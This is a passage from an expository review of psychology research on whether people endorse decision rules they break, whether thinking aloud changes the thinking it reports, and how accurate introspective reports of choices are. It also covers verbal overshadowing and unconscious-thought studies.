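The students did not change their answers merely because someone asked. In about half of the reviews, the researchers showed them a pair of answers that was already consistent. Students who attended both sessions changed only 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. However, this check doesn't rule out pressure to look consistent, because a student who thinks the experimenter wants consistent answers has a reason to change only the inconsistent pairs.

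Students did not improve on one of the six rules, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. The researchers link violations of this rule to judging an outcome against what might have happened instead. If students had been trying only to please the researchers, they would presumably have improved on this rule too. The students' resistance also fits the common defence of the Allais pattern, that losing is worse for someone who could have had a certain million.

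Benjamin and colleagues argue that the revised choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors, the standard Railton's ideal adviser is meant to meet. They accept that no laboratory session fully achieves this. They asked students whether it made sense to answer two particular questions alike, so their figures do not measure the share who rejected a general rule.

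### New evidence from 2026

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the Ohio data, examining each rule separately. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, although some participants contributed many conflicts and others few or none, and some rules came up in more questions than others. After the reanalysis accounted for this, people were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

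Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence people see violations of the other four as mistakes. This is too strong, at least for consistency. People fixed 79% of their conflicts with consistency, and the comparison failed partly because so few people had selected the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts with it in the whole experiment.

They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Those who selected the rule and broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The direction matches the original result, but the rate in the Ohio laboratory had been 71% on the same measure. It is also worrying that 51% of the online participants selected the opposite rule, which would give them an option they had just passed over, compared with 12% in Ohio. Many of the online participants probably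 hadn't understood what they were agreeing to.

Herweg and colleagues changed the Ohio procedure more thoroughly. They offered 237 participants at the University of Bonn four rules and left out the opposites, in case these had made the standard rules look better by comparison. They also called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules" and let everyone review all of their choices, including people who had never selected a rule.

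They also used lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the rule. In one pair, the lotteries pay these amounts in euros:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so the dominance rule requires people to pick Lottery 1. But in the last column, a person who picks Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. The most she can miss out on by picking Lottery 2 is €21. Herweg and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, 42% of 90 people picked the worse lottery.

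In Bonn, 83% selected the dominance rule, but only 40% selected branch independence, which 82% had selected in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes, though for dominance the two were about equally common.

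The 70% figure may exaggerate how many people reject these rules after thinking about them. Someone who turned down the choice assistant at the start, broke its rule and then changed nothing would count as breaking the rule intentionally. She might have thought hard about it, but she might also have been tired or confused, or have liked making her own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision. Their own procedure had the opposite bias. It offered a review only to people who selected a rule, so those who rejected the rule from the start could not add to the evidence against it.

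### Why the results differ

Whether participants were paid for their choices does not explain the disagreement between studies. Violations persisted in Slovic and Tversky's study, which used hypothetical choices, and in the Osnabrück study, which paid for real ones. Benjamin and colleagues also used hypothetical choices but saw a large shift towards the rules. The Ohio and Bonn studies both paid participants according to their decisions, yet their results point in different directions.

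Wording and presentation probably explain some of it. A diagram of coloured circles makes a rule look tidy and gives no hint of why anyone would break it. The Ohio participants also read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, whereas the Bonn participants saw only what they had chosen and what the choice assistant would have chosen. Herweg and colleagues changed several things together, so we can't tell which mattered most. They did compare two layouts for the lotteries, one of which put the amounts side by side so that possible regrets were easy to see, but the layout made no systematic difference to what people chose or revised.

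Pressure to appear consistent is harder to remove, because any experiment that shows people a conflict in their own answers suggests to them that the conflict is a problem. In Ohio, people who had selected the opposite of a standard rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time, even though there is almost no reason to follow such rules. That gives a rough idea of how often people change their choices just to be consistent. The 47% for the standard rules is well above that rate, but the online figures for independence are not.

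The content of the rule seems to matter more than any of this. People accept corrections on rules they can check at a glance, such as transitivity, and resist them on rules about mixtures of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complex rules even after someone points them out, but they also describe persistent violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. These explanations conflict, because a person who hasn't seen that she broke a rule cannot be rejecting it.

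One way to separate them is to ask whether people who understand a rule better are more likely to accept it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West called this the understanding/acceptance principle. If it holds for a disputed rule, that counts in the rule's favour. In the online follow-up to the Ohio experiment, participants who answered more questions about the instructions correctly were more likely to select the independence axiom, which fits the principle. But participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%, a difference that was not reliable.

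So the more reflective participants were no keener on the axiom once they saw what it required. Participants who changed their choices to fit the axiom clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, or that the slower group may have been undecided or confused. Some people may also have used the axiom as a tiebreaker. One participant remarked that the choices that broke it had been the hardest to make.

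### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In more than a third of the Ohio conflicts, people kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. Fatigue is part of the explanation. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be chance. Another version charged people $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. In that version, the share left unresolved rose from 33% the first time to 65% the last time.

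A person may also recognise that her intuition is wrong and follow it anyway, which the psychologists Daniel Walco and Jane Risen call acquiescence. Suppose she can win a prize by drawing a red bean from either of two bowls, one with 1 red bean among 10 and the other with 9 among 100. She works out that the small bowl gives her a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but she reaches for the large one because it has more red beans. If someone asked her which bowl was better, she would sincerely say the small one.

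Explaining the odds will not change what she does, because she already accepts them. The gambler in the previous section, by contrast, may give up his belief when somebody shows him his error. Gilboa's embarrassment test would count her choice as irrational if it embarrassed her, but embarrassment might not stop her from making it again.

Acquiescence is a clear case of people acting against reasoning they endorse, and the experiments on rules show the same mismatch on a larger scale. In Ohio, participants who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't selected it broke it 24% of the time. In Bonn the figures were 41% and 39%, and in the new online experiment 18% and 19%. None of these differences was reliable. A researcher could not have worked out from people's choices whether they wanted to follow a rule, or predicted their choices from the rules they selected.

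Most of these people probably didn't notice that a rule applied when they chose, so we can't conclude that they were all acquiescing. To show acquiescence, an experimenter has to establish that the person knew which option was better when she chose the other one. Leaving a conflict unresolved on a screen at the end of an hour's work is much weaker evidence.

### What people expect of reasoning

The rules in these experiments come from economists, and most people judge reasoning by other standards. In six experiments reported in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues found support for the idea that people see reasoning as a process that a person can start but not override. Once someone begins to reason, people expect her to end up with whatever beliefs, desires and intentions her reasons support.

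People therefore think it is easy for someone to adopt a belief that her evidence supports and hard to adopt one that it doesn't, unless she can control what goes into her reasoning, for instance by forgetting an awkward fact or avoiding the question. The woman with the two bowls is puzzling on this view because she has thought about the odds, hidden nothing from herself and reached the right answer, yet she still acts against it. People who hold this view tend to expect that showing others their mistakes is enough to correct them, but the experiments on rules only partly support this.

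Cusimano and colleagues studied what people think others are able to believe, not which beliefs people approve of. Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo have found, however, that people sometimes consider a belief justified on moral grounds even when it goes beyond the evidence. For example, people might approve of a wife trusting her husband more than the facts warrant because she is being loyal.

Igor Grossmann and colleagues found that people also distinguish between being rational and being reasonable. They associate rationality with logic and the pursuit of one's own interests, and reasonableness with attention to the situation and to other people. Someone who takes the certain million and then gambles in the second Allais choice could accept that she was irrational in the economists' sense and still think she was reasonable. If a researcher asks whether she endorses her reasoning, her answer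 may depend on which standard she thinks the question is about.

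## Thinking aloud: whether a report changes the thought and whether it is true

In the experiments on rules, researchers inferred people's reasoning mainly from their choices. To record the reasoning itself, researchers usually have to ask people to report it. They then have to consider whether reporting changes the reasoning (reactivity) and whether the report is accurate (veridicality).

Ought assumed that making thinking explicit changes it. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that whether it does depends on what the researcher asks people to say.

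### What people can put into words

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can directly report only what they are attending to. Short-term memory holds these items, perhaps four at a time, and a new item may push out an old one. Long-term memory holds far more, but people have to bring an item into short-term memory before they can talk about it.

Suppose she multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. She works out that 7 times 45 is 315, keeps that in mind, adds 450 and gets 765. She can say each of these numbers as she reaches it, but she can't say how she got from 7 times 5 to 35, because she simply remembered the answer. Practice also leaves people with less to report, because they come to do many of the steps without attending to them.

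Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation, according to how much extra processing a person needs to produce the words.

| Level | What the speaker has to do | Sample request | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice thoughts that are already in words | "Think aloud while you multiply 24 by 36" | No change in the thinking or its speed |
| 2 | Find words for thoughts that are not yet in words | "Think aloud while you work out which shape completes this pattern" | Slower, but otherwise much the same thinking |
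| 3 | Select thoughts of a certain kind, or produce information she would not otherwise have attended to | "Give a reason for each move you make" | The thinking itself may change |

The instruction can be identical at Levels 1 and 2. Numbers (Level 1) usually come to mind as words and shapes (Level 2) usually don't, so the speaker has more to do when reporting shapes. At Level 3, the speaker has to do something that was not part of the task. In one study, for example, drivers had to report every traffic hazard they saw, so they had to keep checking whether what they had noticed was a hazard.

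Explaining is a Level 3 activity, even though it can feel like saying what one thinks. Ericsson and Simon argued in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) that someone who explains her thinking to a listener has to spell it out, make clear what she is referring to and check that the listener can follow. This makes her more likely to use orderly methods that are easy to describe. The best-known evidence that talking does harm also comes from requests of this kind, in which people were asked to analyse why they liked certain jams or to describe a face they had seen.

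Ericsson and Simon recommend a few practice tasks before the real one because people are so used to explaining themselves. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". These fragments explain little, which suggests that she is only voicing her thoughts as they occur. If she begins to tell the experimenter why she is starting with the 6, she is explaining as well as thinking aloud.

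When the manager's colleague told her to say her thoughts as they came, he was asking for Level 1 or 2. But she had no practice and he was listening, so she could easily have started arguing for Harding instead.

Ericsson and Simon accept that in ordinary life a listener can change the situation by reacting to what the speaker says. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would give away her plans, and a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. They therefore recommend moving the task to a setting where nobody reacts. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did this by showing chess experts positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to choose a move while thinking aloud. Later researchers confirmed that people who choose well in this setting also tend to do well in tournaments.

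That check is possible in chess because players have tournament results. It would be much harder to show that what the manager says about two files when she is alone with a recorder reflects how she decides after an afternoon of interviews.

### Comparing speech with silence

Researchers usually test for reactivity by having some people think aloud during a task while others do it in silence. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1973 experiment by Karpf in which 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently. Participants saw pairs of letters that differed in size, colour, border and other features, and had to work out which feature marked the correct letter. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who talked took about 50% longer. This matches the model's prediction for Level 2, since the material was visual but easy to name.

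Asking for reasons had a different effect. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Some participants had to state a reason for every move while they practised with two to five disks. They then solved the six-disk puzzle faster and in fewer moves than participants who hadn't given reasons.

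In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey (1971) told some people to state their reasons aloud and others to state them silently. Both groups needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and the two groups did not differ. The benefit apparently came from searching for a reason, and speaking added nothing.

When Ericsson and Simon proposed the model, they had only a handful of experiments on pure thinking aloud. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thinking during a task with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. The result held after they accounted for whether the task was mainly visual. But people who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked silently. Every kind of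 reporting tended to lengthen the task.

This is strong evidence that thinking aloud doesn't generally make people better or worse at the tasks psychologists give them. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the evidence comes from 94 studies and shows the difference between thinking aloud and explaining that he and Simon had predicted decades earlier.

### Same score, different thinking

The pooled studies compared performance, and people can perform equally well with different methods. One person can multiply 24 by 36 by adding 720 and 144. Another can multiply 25 by 36 to get 900, then subtract 36. Both get 864. If thinking aloud made people switch methods, their accuracy might not change, but a record of what they said would not show how they multiply in silence.

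Comparing the steps people took is a more direct test of whether thinking aloud changes thought than counting correct answers. Allen Newell and Simon did this with proofs in logic, where people write down each line they try, including the ones that lead nowhere. They compared seven people who thought aloud with 64 who had worked silently in another laboratory. Both groups explored essentially the same lines about equally often, though seven people is a small sample.

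Ericsson made a similar comparison with the 8-puzzle, in which people slide numbered tiles into a required order. Participants who thought aloud reached the same intermediate goals as silent participants, but they used more moves on the first several puzzles, as if they were planning less. However, they told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group typed their moves into a computer, so the difference could have come from thinking aloud or from the way moves were entered.

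An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found no reliable effect on accuracy across their four tasks combined, even though thinking aloud had improved accuracy on gambles and reduced it on mental addition. They also suspected that researchers who found thinking aloud to be reactive might drop the method without publishing the result, and an average of published studies would omit those cases.

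### Where thinking aloud did make a difference

Russo and colleagues chose their tasks to test the model. Each of 24 students did all four tasks, using a different reporting method for each, and solved 45 problems per task after some practice. Reporting seemed unlikely to affect how students did the gambling task, because they were working with numbers and only had to pick the option with the higher expected payoff. For instance, to choose between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, they had to work out that the first is worth about $2.21 and the second about $2.32.

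The students were less accurate at adding three three-digit numbers in their heads when they thought aloud. This fits Ericsson and Simon's warning that talking might disrupt tasks that require people to keep a lot in mind, since the students had to remember partial sums. The improvement on gambles does not fit the model, in which talking can slow answers but not improve them.

Russo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities is tedious, and a student working silently can save effort with a rough shortcut, but one who knows an experimenter is listening may do the calculation properly. Students who thought aloud also took 22% longer over the gambles, about 41 seconds instead of 34. Hearing their own partial results may have helped them too. Russo and colleagues call all this speculative, and each of their accuracy figures came from only six students,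 so the size of the effects is quite uncertain.

If the explanation is right, having a listener changed people's thinking more than talking did. Records of reasoning would then show unusually careful thinking, even if the participants followed the instructions perfectly.

Reporting only at the end does not fully avoid the problem. The students who reported afterwards knew they would have to, and knowing this also changed their accuracy or speed on some tasks. They may have tried harder, or memorised a few steps so they would have something to say. The manager might likewise read the files differently if she knew her colleague would ask about them later.

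*How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that older adults did better when they thought aloud on Raven's Matrices, a common test of reasoning ability in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The first experiment tested 30 younger and 31 older adults, and the second tested another 30 older adults with an average age of 73. The older adults' scores rose by 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations in the two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted in *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* (2010). The smaller gain is worth about 11 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Thinking aloud did not affect performance on the other tasks.

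By contrast, the students in Russo and colleagues' experiment showed no reliable change in accuracy or time on Raven's Matrices. Both samples were small, but it seems that thinking aloud can change performance on a task for some people and not others. A researcher could therefore find no effect in undergraduates, assume the method is harmless, and use it on people whose thinking it changes a great deal.

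### What talk reveals about reflection tests

Cognitive reflection tests are a good case for thinking aloud because psychologists have often inferred how people thought from their answers. One question is what place a runner is in after she passes the person in second place. Many people think of first place, but the answer is second. The standard interpretation is that people give the tempting answer when they haven't reflected and the correct one when they have.

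In 2017, Szaszi and colleagues had people think aloud during the original, mathematical version of the test. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77% of the correct responses in that study began with the correct answer, so those responses involved no tempting answer to overcome. In 39% of the cases where people gave the tempting wrong answer, they had reflected on their first response. Researchers who used only the scores to judge who had reflected would often have been wrong.

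Byrd and colleagues then tried a ten-question verbal version that requires little mathematics. They recruited 99 people on a university campus and randomly assigned them to think aloud or work silently. They detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of correct or tempting answers, but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

After each question, both the silent participants and those thinking aloud had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. Being asked this might have alerted both groups to the traps and reduced any difference between them, although scores did not rise as the test went on.

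The recordings mostly supported the standard interpretation, but with many exceptions. In the campus study, 19.8% of correct answers came without any sign of reflection, and 28.5% of tempting answers came with some. Among 102 people who later took the test online while thinking aloud, the figures were 31.5% and 24.2%.

These figures depend on how fully people voiced their thoughts. Raters listened for whether a person reconsidered her first answer and whether she gave a reason for or against any answer. Someone who says only "second" does neither aloud, but she might have thought of first place and rejected it before speaking. Relying on spoken reasons is also awkward because the instructions told participants not to explain themselves.

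Byrd and colleagues seem to contradict themselves when they discuss their results. They first write that people gave correct answers after thinking of the tempting wrong answer, and later that people who answered correctly were very unlikely to have considered it. Their data on individuals support the second statement, because people who thought of more tempting answers also gave more of them. Many correct answers could still have counted as reflective because the person voiced a reason.

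### What gets lost and what gets made up

A report can be incomplete even when giving it doesn't change the thinking. On Ericsson and Simon's model, every report is incomplete, because people can't voice steps they didn't attend to. Ericsson and Simon also expected people to fall silent when the task needed all their attention, so a gap in the recording is weak evidence that the person wasn't thinking.

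People are more likely to report thoughts they never had when they report after a task rather than during it. Russo and colleagues compared reports given during a task with several kinds given immediately after it. Students who reported afterwards with only their answer in front of them forgot a great deal. On Raven's Matrices, they made an average of 4.6 statements, compared with 17.7 from students who thought aloud.

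Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. On mental addition they made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 in reports made during the task. Some of the extra statements may have been real thoughts that people had been too busy to voice. But people can also easily look at a column of numbers and work out what they must have done, which Russo and colleagues regard as a likely source of fabrication.

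The wording of a question also affects how much the answer can show. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by aiming for a particular intermediate position. If he asks whether she did, she can say yes without remembering anything. If he asks whether she had any intermediate aims, and which, she has to come up with the right one, although she now knows what sort of answer he wants. The best evidence is an unprompted remark that she is trying to reach that position. Ericsson and Simon note that all three reports have the same content but are not equally good evidence for it.

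They were especially wary of general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" A person might answer from memory, but she might also redo one of the problems in her head and describe that, or describe how she knows the tasks should be done. The last possibility is a particular problem for studying everyday reasoning, because the answer may describe reasoning she endorses but did not use.

### Explanations without memory

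In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little or no access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked whether position might have influenced their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

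Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from common beliefs about what makes someone prefer one thing to another. They also found that people were no better at identifying the real influences on their own behaviour than observers were at guessing them. If someone who wasn't there can give the same account, it probably doesn't come from memory.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an even odder effect in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they usually explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the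 rejected face had, such as earrings.

An explanation of that kind cannot be a memory of the decision, so it shows that people can produce a convincing reason on the spot and believe it. But it doesn't follow that they make up their reasons when nobody has switched the photograph. A person who believes she is holding the face she picked can reasonably look at it for what she liked, and if it hasn't been switched, she will often find it.

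Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for information that people had never attended to, so people had to infer their answers. On this account, the stocking study casts doubt on people's answers to "why" questions, but not on what someone reports when they say "carry the 2" while doing arithmetic.

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that to test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask people about information that is relevant to their decision, which the researchers in the stocking study did not do. If a shopper inspects the pairs from left to right and tends to favour the latest pair when it seems no worse than the others, she will often choose the one on the right. She has compared the stockings' quality, and position affected only the order in which she compared them. When she denies that she chose by position,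 she may be correctly describing what she considered.

I find this persuasive about the shopper's denial, but it doesn't make the other half of her report true. If she says she picked the pair on the right because the knit was finer, she is wrong about the stockings, though she may be right that she believed the knit was finer at the time.

### Checking reports against a hundred choices

To check whether people describe their choices accurately, researchers need other evidence of how those people chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used the choices themselves as that evidence. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, from a table that described both options on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had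 combined the attributes.

The standard model of such a choice multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight the person gives that attribute, then adds up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Home A's total is 0.715 and Home B's is 0.575, so this person should pick A. Someone who weighted size and kitchen equally would pick B. From enough choices like this, a researcher can work out which weights best fit a person.

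People also take shortcuts. They may decide based on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted both the standard model and models with these shortcuts, and checked on simulated choosers that the fitting gave the right answer. The standard model was the best fit for only 40% of participants. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

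Morris and colleagues then brought in observers, who saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out her weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. If people know their own reasoning only by watching what they choose, the observers should have done as well as the participants.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
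|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights well, and better than the observers did. They described their method less accurately. More than half got at least part of it wrong, but they clearly knew something, since only about 17% would have got it entirely right by guessing. The manager might know that ease with clients mattered most to her and still be wrong about whether she had weighed it against anything else.

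The accuracy about weights surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, the average prediction was 0.44. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On average, the experts predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

The advantage over observers suggests that people can introspect on these choices, but doesn't prove it. A participant might know from past experience that she hates small homes, and infer her weights from that. Morris and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. They accept that neither result is conclusive.

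The experiment also made accurate introspection easier in some ways. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to report it. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the table named every attribute they would later rate. Morris and colleagues consider their accuracy figures to be lower bounds, because any flaw in the fitted models would make true reports look less accurate. That interpretation is reasonable for these choices, but people could be much less accurate about choices they make without a table or a reminder to pay attention.

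The results are compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them and were trying to weigh, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that the shoppers had no reason to consider. The manager could accurately report how much she cared about references and writing without knowing that she also favoured Harding because he was the last person she had spoken to before lunch. Morris and colleagues add that people choosing between other people may not want to know about their own biases or admit them.

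The accuracy of individuals' reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention and how much insight people believed they had into themselves, among other things, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. Researchers therefore can't identify accurate reporters by asking people how much insight they have into themselves.

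Morris and colleagues also asked participants which way of choosing they thought people should use. Comparing the answers with the fitted models would show how often people's everyday reasoning in this task differed from the reasoning they endorsed, but the paper does not analyse the answers.

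## Giving reasons for a judgement

People tend to do better at the Tower of Hanoi when they state a reason for each move. A good move in that puzzle follows from rules that anyone can put into words, but the manager's preference for Harding may not follow from such rules. If her colleague asks why she wants him, she has to look for reasons, and the ones she finds may change her preference.

The psychologist Timothy Wilson, who worked with Nisbett on the stocking study, proposed an explanation of how giving reasons could do harm. When people are asked why they like something, they think of reasons that are plausible and easy to express, and assume these are why they like it. When they then make a judgement, they give those reasons more weight than before.

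Suppose a woman is comparing two jams. Her liking depends 70% on flavour, which she can't describe, and 30% on texture, which she can. Jam A scores 8 for flavour and 3 for texture, and Jam B scores 5 and 8, so she prefers A by 6.5 to 5.9. Then someone asks for her reasons, and she talks mainly about texture. If this reverses the two weights, she prefers B by 7.1 to 4.5, even though the flavour and texture scores are the same as before.

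### Jam and college courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this idea on 49 college students. The students tasted five strawberry jams, which the experimenters had picked to cover a range of quality as judged by trained tasters. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Everyone then rated the jams. Newell and Shanks describe this procedure in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded* in The MIT Press Reader.

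Among students who had written about their studies, the correlation between their ranking of the jams and the experts' ranking was 0.55. Among those who had given reasons, it was 0.11, close to zero.

However, the students' reasons matched their ratings well. A student who praised a jam's fruitiness tended to rate it highly. The reasons may therefore have accurately described judgements that the students would not have made if they had not been asked to explain them. A researcher who only checked whether the reasons fitted the ratings would not have noticed a problem. Newell and Shanks suggest a less interesting explanation, that students who expected someone to check their consistency may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had written.

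In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, some rated how much each piece of information about each course had influenced them, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) report in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* that rating every piece of information did more harm than analysing reasons. They also report that the control group remembered more of the important information.

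Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks did harm in different ways. Giving reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria. Rating every attribute showed them something good and something bad about every course, so the courses seemed more alike. The manager's score sheet could likewise make Harding and Webb seem more alike to her.

### Whose standard the choice has to meet

A student who disagrees with professional tasters about jam isn't necessarily wrong, because she may have different tastes. Newell and Shanks raise this objection to other experiments, in which the researchers themselves decided which of several imaginary cars was best, giving cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. The objection is weaker for courses, because students have to choose without knowing what the courses are like, and more experienced people can tell them something useful.

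In 1993, Wilson and other colleagues avoided the problem by judging choices by the choosers' own later opinions. They let students choose an art poster to keep, but first asked some of them to list their reasons for liking or disliking each one. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. This is better evidence than the jam study that giving reasons can mislead people about what they want. It also suggests that the choice people can best defend may not be the one they will still favour weeks later.

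Basketball predictions can be checked against the results of the games, rather than against anyone's opinion. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked people to predict the winners of college games. Those who thought about their reasons predicted less accurately than those who went with their gut feeling. A fan may base her overall impression of a team on dozens of games but mention only a recent defeat and an injured player when she gives her reasons.

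The jam study has other weaknesses. Each group had only about 25 students, and most of those who gave reasons did so after tasting all five jams, when they could easily have mixed some up. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons for each jam immediately after tasting it, and their rankings agreed more closely with the experts'. The harm may therefore have come partly from the delay, though five people are too few to establish this. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

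Thorsteinson and Withrow ran a similar test with 153 students and four imaginary apartments. The students read 15 facts about each apartment, one at a time. One group then spent four minutes listing what they liked and disliked. Their ratings did not differ reliably from those of students who rated the apartments immediately, thought about them silently or did an unrelated task. With about 38 students in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. But Wilson's explanation also predicts little harm here, because the students received every fact as a phrase, so none was hard to put into words.

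Giving reasons may also make preferences less stable. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people rated the same things twice within about an hour. In one, 32 students rated the attractiveness of Chinese characters. Those who had to think of clear reasons changed their ratings by an average of 7.9 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.8 points for those who relied on first impressions. Ratings of paintings and jelly beans showed the same pattern. In the jelly bean experiment, people who received no instructions about how to judge were about as consistent as those who relied on first impressions, so giving reasons seems to have caused the instability. But several of these differences were barely statistically significant, and the students asked to think hard about the characters spent less than five seconds on each.

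### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some of them then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. A witness can easily say that a man had a beard and dark hair, but describing how his features fit together is much harder. She may then rely too much on the parts she described. Researchers did not find this effect with things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

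Schooler (2014) acknowledged that the effect was sometimes difficult to replicate. He had also argued that scientific findings often shrink as researchers repeat them, so he expected a large replication planned by others to support one of his claims whatever the result.

About 90 researchers published their method in advance and ran the experiment in two versions (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014, *Registered replication report*). When people described the robber immediately after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they waited 20 minutes and described him shortly before the line-up, the difference was 16 points.

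Describing a face can therefore make people worse at recognising it, but by less than the original experiment suggested, and the effect depends heavily on when they describe it. This fits a temporary effect better than permanent damage to the memory, which should be about as great whether the description comes early or late. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky argued in 2004 for another explanation, that describing a face makes people more reluctant to pick anyone. If the robber is always in the line-up, picking no one is always an error, so an experimenter can easily mistake this caution for a worse memory.

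### Distraction against deliberation

If looking for reasons can spoil a judgement, people might judge better without consciously thinking at all. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued roughly this about complicated choices. In their view, conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once, while unconscious thought can weigh many properly when a person is busy with something else.

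In a well-known experiment published in 2006, people read a series of facts about four imaginary cars. Some then thought about the cars for a few minutes, while others solved anagrams. Afterwards, 60% of those who had solved anagrams chose the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the cars, which is the rate expected from choosing at random.

Other researchers got mixed results. In Acker's 2008 meta-analysis of 17 experiments, only five showed a statistically significant advantage for distraction. These five had the largest effects and the smallest samples, a common pattern when findings are due to chance. In 2011, supporters of the theory pooled more studies and found a small overall advantage. They argued that distraction helps only under certain conditions, such as when the distracting task is a word search.

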